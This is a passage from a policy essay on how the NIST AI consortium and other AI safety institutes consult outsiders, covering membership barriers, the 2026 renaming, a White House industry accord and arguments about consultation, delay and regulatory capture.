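This rule is sensible for much of the work. A group measuring whether a model helps with chemical weapons needs chemists and people who can run the tests. The rule is harder to defend when the consortium discusses which effects on society are worth measuring, because people who have lived with those effects may know something that the engineers do not.

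Suppose a tenants' association has letters from 200 people whom a screening program rejected for flats. It could offer the letters as data, and in 2023 it could also have claimed expertise in fairness. NIST estimates that its current application form takes about five minutes to complete, but the association would later have to get the tenants' consent, document the data in a form researchers can use, and send somebody to meetings for months. With one part-time policy officer, it might be able to take part in only one task group, while a large company could assign a specialist to each.

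NIST cannot pay the association under a CRADA, whereas the residents' organisation in Philadelphia had public money for its own planners. Without such money, a small member will probably just comment on documents that better-staffed members have written. First come, first served selection adds a smaller disadvantage, since organisations that check the Federal Register daily are likely to apply first.

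Civil society groups could still join under technical selection. Benefits Data Trust, which worked to make social programmes easier and more dignified to use, joined alongside Amazon and BP. Civic Hacker, a firm that wants technology to serve oppressed communities, was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos. Both had technical work to offer. The groups most likely to be missing are those that mainly have their members' trust or experience to offer, such as a tenants' association, a local union branch or a patients' group.

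Such groups may still be able to reach NIST through a larger member, with the usual drawbacks of umbrella bodies. They can also comment on NIST's published drafts, which requires no agreement and no staff time after the deadline.

### Tracing what members changed

A member's influence is harder to trace than a commenter's. Comments are written and dated, but a member may make its best point on a small group call, and NIST may later adopt that point without recording its source.

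In 2023, NIST wrote that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The call, as updated by NIST in October 2026, omits those words and offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members. Outsiders therefore have less official help in finding out what the consortium is working on than they did three years ago.

Guidelines that NIST issues in successive drafts offer better evidence. The agency published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024, took public comments, and issued a revised draft in January 2025. Readers can compare the two drafts and check whether a change matches a public request from a commenter or a member. As with the California report, a match would make influence plausible but would not prove it.

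In the clearer case of the DualChem benchmark, Scale AI influenced what the institute could do but not what it prioritised, because the government chose the subject.

Members' most lasting effect may be on technical standards set outside NIST. One current task group writes "zero drafts", thorough preliminary versions of these standards. NIST passes them to private standards bodies, which develop them further and decide on the final text. A member that helps with a zero draft can shape wording that companies will use for years, even after a new government has rewritten NIST's own guidance. Large companies often have people on the standards bodies as well, so they can defend their wording there, where a charity may no longer be present.

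### The AI Action Plan and the new names

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for views on an AI Action Plan. The request covered American AI policy as a whole and drew the more than 10,000 comments mentioned earlier. Groups outside the consortium could use it to comment on the institute, though the government had not proposed anything specific for them to support or oppose.

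The plan followed in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. It gave the institute several tasks:

- testing advanced models for national security risks together with their developers
- examining Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions
- helping other federal agencies to carry out their own evaluations
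- holding meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about evaluation

The dates make it hard to tell how much the commenters influenced this. The government had renamed the institute CAISI in June, after the comments closed but a month before it published the plan. If the comments persuaded officials to drop "safety" from the name, the public learned of the change before it saw any reasons for it. The change in January 2025 to an administration that distrusted AI regulation would be enough to explain the new name.

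For almost a year after that, the group was still called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, although the AI Safety Institute no longer existed. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to AI measurement, innovation and adoption. Promoting the use of American AI became one of its aims. Among its reasons, NIST cited a 2025 executive order and the Action Plan, which had used the name "NIST AI Consortium" ten months earlier.

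NIST's announcement does not mention consulting the members. They did not have to reapply, but each "must sign an amendment agreeing to the changes that have been made". This wording suggests that most members received a finished decision and could accept it or, presumably, leave. Officials may have discussed the changes informally with some members, since they work together regularly. It is unclear whether the government asked members about the institute's own renaming in 2025.

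The six task groups show where the work now lies.

| Task group | What it does |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts on testing | Writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Develops tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST research programme |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI |
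| BENGAL | Looks for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks, with an American intelligence research agency |
| Documentation cards | Writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shares methods for measuring AI risks in these fields |

The last of these existed before, and NIST restarted it. Much of the list would have fitted the old consortium, so members who joined to work on safety still have some relevant work. But none of the groups is mainly about workforce skills, authenticating content or how society responds to AI, which were three of the nine areas in 2023. BENGAL's full name includes "bias effects", but its stated aim is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, which is a different concern from discrimination in hiring or housing.

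The list of expertise that NIST wants from applicants changed too. It has gone from 17 fields to 11. These seven disappeared:

- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- red-teaming
- cooperation between humans and AI
- socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people who use it
- fairness

Security vulnerabilities is the only new field, and the other ten remain. NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the five field names that contained it, to match the president's order of 29 September.

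Fairness and socio-technical methods were probably the easiest routes into the consortium for a civil rights group. Such a group can still apply under governance, and a union can apply under workforce skills or economic analysis. But fewer of them are likely to apply when the call no longer mentions the problems they work on. NIST also warns that activities may change with the government's priorities, so an organisation that joins for one project has no assurance that the project will continue.

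Both American institutions changed direction after outsiders joined, as the British institute did in February 2025. The American members were in a slightly better position than the British public because NIST needed their agreement to amend their contract. In theory, a large group of members could have jointly refused to sign. There is no sign that anyone organised this, and losing a few charities would hardly have stopped NIST, which was looking for new members at the same time.

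### The White House accord

The most prominent American decision on AI safety in 2026 did not go through the consortium. On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Those that train and deploy the most advanced models are to have four layers of control:

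1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company fixes any problems

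The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary and has no penalties or timetable. It allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, so Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought it left room for a tougher federal regime. In the meantime, he wrote, it made self-regulation the official response to a run of alarming safety failures.

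#### Who wrote it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation he had the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, draws on Gold's report and one in Politico to add that he was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft round before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

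Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Each participant could refuse to agree, so this was a negotiation rather than a consultation.

None of the people in these accounts came from a charity, a union or a university. The process took at most a little over a week, which left no time for an open call or for consulting the consortium. The reporters may have missed some private conversations, but a wide consultation would have been hard to keep secret.

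The accord is an unusually clear case for studying influence because the reports identify who wrote the draft, who received it and what happened next. Nobody has established as much about the Indian or British institute. However, all the sources are anonymous, and some may have talked to both outlets, so the two reports can't be treated as fully independent. Without Zuckerberg's first draft, it is also impossible to tell how much the officials changed it.

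A defender of this approach could argue that the companies have to carry out the controls, and may comply better with a text their own leaders agreed to than with one written for them. The approach also produced commitments within days of the idea. But the signatories chose which duties to accept, and people who might have asked for deadlines, published audits or penalties were not there. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

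#### What it leaves for the institute and its members

The US institute has no role in any of the four layers Mascellino describes. A private auditor could do the external check, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor has an interest in choosing a lenient one. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This overlaps with the first of the consortium's nine original areas, developing guidelines and best practices for industry. If the six companies settle the main questions among themselves, the other members will have less to influence, even if NIST listens to them carefully.

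In Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), Indian industry experts noted the narrow circle of signatories and called for a commitment that brings together all stakeholders and deals with problems such as deepfakes. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

### The institute at the end of 2026

Other decisions in Washington have been even less open than the accord. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not comment on it.

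In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence leads it, and the vice president and the treasury secretary are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers. This could bring in outside expertise, though from a small group that the president selects.

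The government hired a director for the institute in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the institute as acting director. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

The lack of published evaluations affects outsiders more than another change of name would. Published evaluations let a university repeat a test, a company dispute a result and a charity point out a harm that the testers missed. While the reports stay unpublished, only the government and perhaps the developers know what the institute has found. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests seems to want it stronger, but more money alone would not restart publication.

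## Arguments for and against consulting widely before founding a safety institute

The British and American governments announced their institutes without first consulting the public, and the Indian government consulted only organisations it had invited. Whether they should have consulted more widely depends on three arguments for doing so and four against. Consulting widely here means issuing an open call and making some effort to reach people who would not otherwise hear of it.

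### Consultation supplies knowledge

1. Officials lack some of the knowledge they need to design a good institute.
2. People outside government have this knowledge.
3. A wide consultation would bring it to officials in a form they can use.
4. Officials should therefore consult widely before they settle the design.

Officials lack some of this knowledge, but a wide consultation may not provide it. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Most comments on AI are too short to offer much of either. In addition, 56% of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of the commenters accounted for 55% of all such citations.

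Citing one's own research is fine if it is the best available, and officials may need only a few good submissions. If so, they could invite a dozen specialists and skip the open call. The main reason to keep the open call is that officials don't always know whom to invite. In *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*, a set of comments published by the Science Media Centre, the president of the Royal Statistical Society urged the British institute to hear from statisticians and data scientists, who help develop new ways of testing AI. Officials inviting AI companies and rights groups could easily overlook them.

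The argument for consulting widely is strongest when many people each hold part of the relevant knowledge, such as what goes wrong when hospitals or benefits offices use AI. It is much weaker for the design of weapons tests, which few people understand and fewer can discuss in public.

### Consultation makes the institute legitimate

An institute is legitimate to people if they have good reason to accept its work even when they dislike a particular result.

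1. People have more reason to accept an institute if they had a fair chance to influence its design.
2. A wide consultation gives the people affected that chance.
3. A wide consultation therefore makes the institute more legitimate to them.

Very few people take part in consultations. Even in Australia, which had the best response of the three countries Aaronson and Moreno compared, almost no one affected by AI took part. An elected government might add that voters have already authorized it to set up a testing body.

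The usual reply is that a consultation only has to give people the chance to take part, as an election does for those who choose not to vote. This is reasonable if people knew about the consultation and the question was still open. But most people never hear about a request for comment, as they would about an election.

Public trust certainly needs repair. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, and an OECD survey in which 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government. An institute that depends on both companies and government starts at a disadvantage. But neither survey shows that consultation raises trust, and Aaronson and Moreno doubt it will if officials don't respond to what people tell them.

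### Consultation wins developers' cooperation

1. Without legal powers, an institute can test unreleased models only if their developers cooperate.
2. Developers cooperate more readily with an institute they helped to design.
3. The government should therefore consult them before founding it.

Developers' cooperation seems to depend mostly on things other than consultation. Three companies promised Britain early or priority access in June 2023, before there was a plan for an institute. The interruption in autumn 2026 followed a White House request and had nothing to do with how Britain had consulted the companies. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold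 new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration later withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Talking to developers early could still help with practical matters, such as how testers store a model and who sees the results. A company that is satisfied on these points has fewer excuses to refuse. But this is a reason to meet a handful of companies, probably in private, and not to consult charities, unions or the public, whose demands might even make developers less willing to cooperate.

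### Consultation costs time

1. AI is advancing quickly, so each month without testing carries a risk.
2. A wide consultation delays the first tests.
3. The benefits of consulting first are too small to justify the delay, since the government can also consult later.
4. The government should therefore found the institute first.

Consulting widely need not cause a long delay. A ministry can recruit staff and write tests while it consults, much as the British taskforce was getting started during the 12-week consultation of 2023. The public dialogues that Konya and colleagues ran took about two weeks each.

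Some long delays in AI policy have happened without any consultation. When the UK government replied to its white paper in February 2024, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey complained to the Science Media Centre that the reply lacked urgency. He expected it to take "a couple of years" before AI providers had any statutory duties. Almost three years later, Britain still has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI.

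However, consultation can also delay difficult decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay" playbook that has postponed regulation in other fields until long after it was needed. A government under pressure could use repeated rounds of consultation in the same way. Publishing a closing date and a date for the official reply would make this harder, though ministers can miss their own deadlines, as happened with India's paper on AI regulation.

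### Consultation gives industry a path to capture

1. AI companies have more money, staff and technical knowledge than other participants.
2. A wide consultation gives everyone a route to officials, and the companies can make the most of it.
3. The institute's design therefore moves towards the companies' interests and away from the public's.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives similar reasons why AI is prone to capture: innovation is fast, companies know much more than officials, and resources are concentrated. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and the dominant technology companies have a stake in the outcome. But an open consultation may not give these companies much that they do not already have.

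#### The interview study

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) investigated how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and other researchers, six with people from American civil society and philanthropy, and four with people from European and British think tanks. The table shows the number of interviews in which participants named each channel of influence as important.

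| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote research and researchers that suit them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information, or release only what helps them | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
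| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and events, and build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt a formal process | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Information overload is the channel of industry influence closest to a written consultation, and the only interviewee who raised it was referring to the many comments companies had sent NIST on a set of AI guidelines. Companies mostly seem to use other routes. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington. Industry also had 77% of the registered meetings on AI with senior members of the European Commission.

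The counts do not show how well each channel works. The interviewers did not choose the sample at random, and they gave people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the companies' own account is missing.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. No interviewee thought companies were seeking capture through governance structures, the category that includes the design of an institute. But the US institute was only about three months old, so there had been little time for anyone to notice such attempts.

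#### Newer evidence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers. The researchers found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most of which were published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

This is good evidence that companies use many tactics, but as Birhane and colleagues state, it does not measure how common capture is. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum but 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The two people who labelled each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases and had none in common in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law, do not require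 influence over a regulator.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can overwhelm regulators with information through public comments alone. They saw more risk in the few organisations, of several kinds, that repeatedly cite their own work.

Someone worried about capture could reply that open calls also carry risks. If a company funds a university centre that then submits a comment, officials may mistake an industry view for an independent one. Other groups can use the call to protect their own interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and health care providers, any of which might push a government towards rules that suit them.

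Even so, the capture argument is stronger against private meetings than against open consultation. If a minister cancels the open call, the companies still have their lobbyists and meetings, so the cancellation mostly shuts out everyone else.

### Telling capture from reliance on expertise

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, an institute that takes a developer's advice has not been captured if the advice serves the public. Tran and colleagues cite a related point from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough to prove capture.

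People disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Observers therefore need a way to recognize capture without settling this disagreement.

One such sign is what an institute does when a company's advice conflicts with independent evidence. Suppose a developer tells the institute that a test of whether AI models can help with biological weapons is misleading and should be dropped. The institute asks a university laboratory to repeat the test, and drops it after the laboratory finds the same flaw. The institute has justifiably relied on expertise, even though the developer got what it wanted. If the institute drops the test without checking, and over the next two years abandons other tests that the developer fails while keeping those it passes, capture is much more likely.

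A single case of an institute siding with a company proves little, since the company may be right. The pattern across cases is more informative, and an institute that has sometimes acted against a developer's interests because the evidence supported doing so has a good defence against the charge of favouring developers. But outsiders can see a pattern only if the institute publishes its results and reasons, which the American institute has stopped doing. Experts consulted as independent must also have real independence from developers, and most computer science academics have at some point worked for a large technology company or received its money, according to Casper and colleagues.

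Capture can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff who fear losing access to the next model may assess the current one leniently and sincerely believe they are being pragmatic.

### Consultation spreads the remit too thinly

1. A wide consultation produces requests to study many different harms.
2. Ministers grant many of these requests because refusing them is unpopular.
3. The budget and the number of skilled testers do not grow to match.
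4. Each subject therefore gets less attention, and the testing suffers.

People want many different things from AI policy. Preventing harm came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Skilled staff are also scarce. An institute with 100 testers can assign 25 to each of four subjects, but only 10 to each of ten subjects.

Yet ministers seem to find it easy to refuse requests. The Indian government's announcement did not mention most of what the Digital Empowerment Foundation had requested. Britain gave its institute a broad remit in 2023 and narrowed it in 2025, both times without consulting. Extra tasks can also come from an institute's supporters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the British institute against overstretching its technical staff, but they also want it to support Britain's AI testing firms and help with government procurement.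 They accept that supporting the firms would require a wider mandate.

The risk is greater when a new institute has a weak minister and no settled priorities. The government could reduce it by telling respondents, for example, that the institute has enough staff for four subjects and asking them to choose which four. Respondents who want bias on the list would then have to decide what to leave out.

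### Consultation can lend approval to a decision already taken

1. A government sometimes consults after it has settled the main questions.
2. The consultation makes it look as though outsiders helped to shape the decision.
3. Participants lend the decision their approval in this way even if they oppose it.
4. No consultation would therefore be better than one that cannot change the decision.

Colombia's consultation on its AI plan fits this description fairly well. Aaronson and Moreno report that the ministry had already consulted academics, industry leaders and other stakeholders before it asked the public. It then published the plan almost unchanged.

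Even a late consultation can matter, because smaller questions may still be open and it creates a public record of objections. It can also weaken the government's position. Britain's copyright consultation, for example, gave opponents of the ministers' preferred option an official figure to quote.

Invited groups still have to decide whether to take part. If charities boycott a consultation, officials will hear mainly from companies and may take the charities' silence as consent. A group can protect itself to some extent by asking beforehand which questions are open, and by publishing its own submission so that nobody can present its attendance as agreement. This works less well for small groups, because few people read what they publish.

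### Two institutes with the same budget

Suppose two governments each give a new institute the same annual budget. One founds its institute in a month and promises to consult later. The other holds an open consultation for a year first, so its institute starts 11 months later.

Suppose also that the early institute has a design fault, such as an unsuitable host, that costs it 20% of its useful work, and that a year of consultation would have prevented the fault. The fault cancels out the early start after a certain time:

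**break-even time = head start ÷ share of work lost = 11 ÷ 0.2 = 55 months**

If the promised consultation leads the government to fix the fault after 18 months, the early institute has lost only 3.6 months of work and is still well ahead. A fault that reduced its work by 60% would cancel out the lead after about 18 months. If the year of consultation had only an even chance of catching the fault, the late institute might have it too, and the early institute would on average keep its lead for 99 months with the smaller fault and about 26 months with the larger one.

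A shorter consultation is easier to justify. If it delays the institute by three months and catches the same 20% fault, it makes up for the delay in 15 months. A consultation that runs alongside recruitment may cause no delay.

This calculation treats every month as equally valuable and counts only testing. A dangerous model might come out in the sixth month, when only the early institute could examine it. On the other hand, the late institute might have public support that helps it survive a change of government. The better choice depends on facts like these:

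| Question | Founding in a month is better if | Consulting for a year is better if |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will risky models appear? | Within the year | Probably later |
| How easily can the design change? | A minister can change it | A statute fixes it |
| What power will the institute have? | It tests models by agreement | It can compel or penalise people |
| Who has the necessary knowledge? | Officials, or experts they can hire quickly | People whom officials don't know |
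| Will later consultation happen? | The government has committed itself to a date | The government has only promised it |

Ministers have been able to change the British institute's remit easily. This favours founding an institute early, because they could correct mistakes quickly, but it also makes anything that consultation respondents win less secure.

The main weakness of founding an institute before consulting widely is that the promised consultation may never happen. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the British government's promise to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models, but the consultation seems never to have opened. A founding budget that expired after two years unless the government had consulted would be harder to ignore than a promise.

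### Remedies and the premises they repair

A government can weaken several of the objections by changing how it consults, or by giving the institute a power that it lacks.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish submissions | Companies can make the most of a consultation | Rivals and critics can check their claims | Private meetings stay private |
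| Reply with reasons | Consultation makes a settled decision look shared | Readers can see which requests officials refused, and why | Officials can discuss a comment and change nothing |
| Pay civil society to take part | Companies have more money and staff | Small groups can afford to answer in detail | Groups may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them |
| Reserve seats | People have a fair chance to influence the design | Groups can object before each decision, including later ones | A majority can outvote them |
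| Hold citizens' panels | A consultation reaches the people affected | People with no organisation behind them take part | Panels are small, and organisers choose the briefing |
| Give statutory access to models | Testing depends on developers' cooperation | Companies lose much of their leverage | Access alone does not stop a dangerous release |

Publishing submissions is the easiest of these measures, and in India it would have shown what the invited companies asked for, but it would not be enough alone. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules could do much to curb industry influence, and one thought the stage before anyone drafts a law was potentially the most important. To cover that stage, a ministry would also have to publish records of its early meetings.

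An institute that replies to comments with reasons may still change little in response to them. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 American federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Some of the rejections were no doubt right, and a reasoned refusal is still more useful to a charity than silence.

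Payment and reserved seats would do more to even out resources. But a ministry that pays its critics directly can stop paying them, so a separate body should distribute the money. Reserved seats help little if companies hold most of the others, and Wei and colleagues warn that too many industry members on an advisory council could itself lead to capture. They describe their proposals, which include independent funding and better access for civil society, as preliminary.

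Statutory access would do the most to reduce developers' leverage over the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making the British institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The concern is fair but would not arise if a separate regulator held the power.

A harder problem is that most of the leading developers are outside Britain. If the White House again asked American companies to withhold their models, a British access law would require them to share them. The companies would then have to choose between the British market and good relations with Washington.
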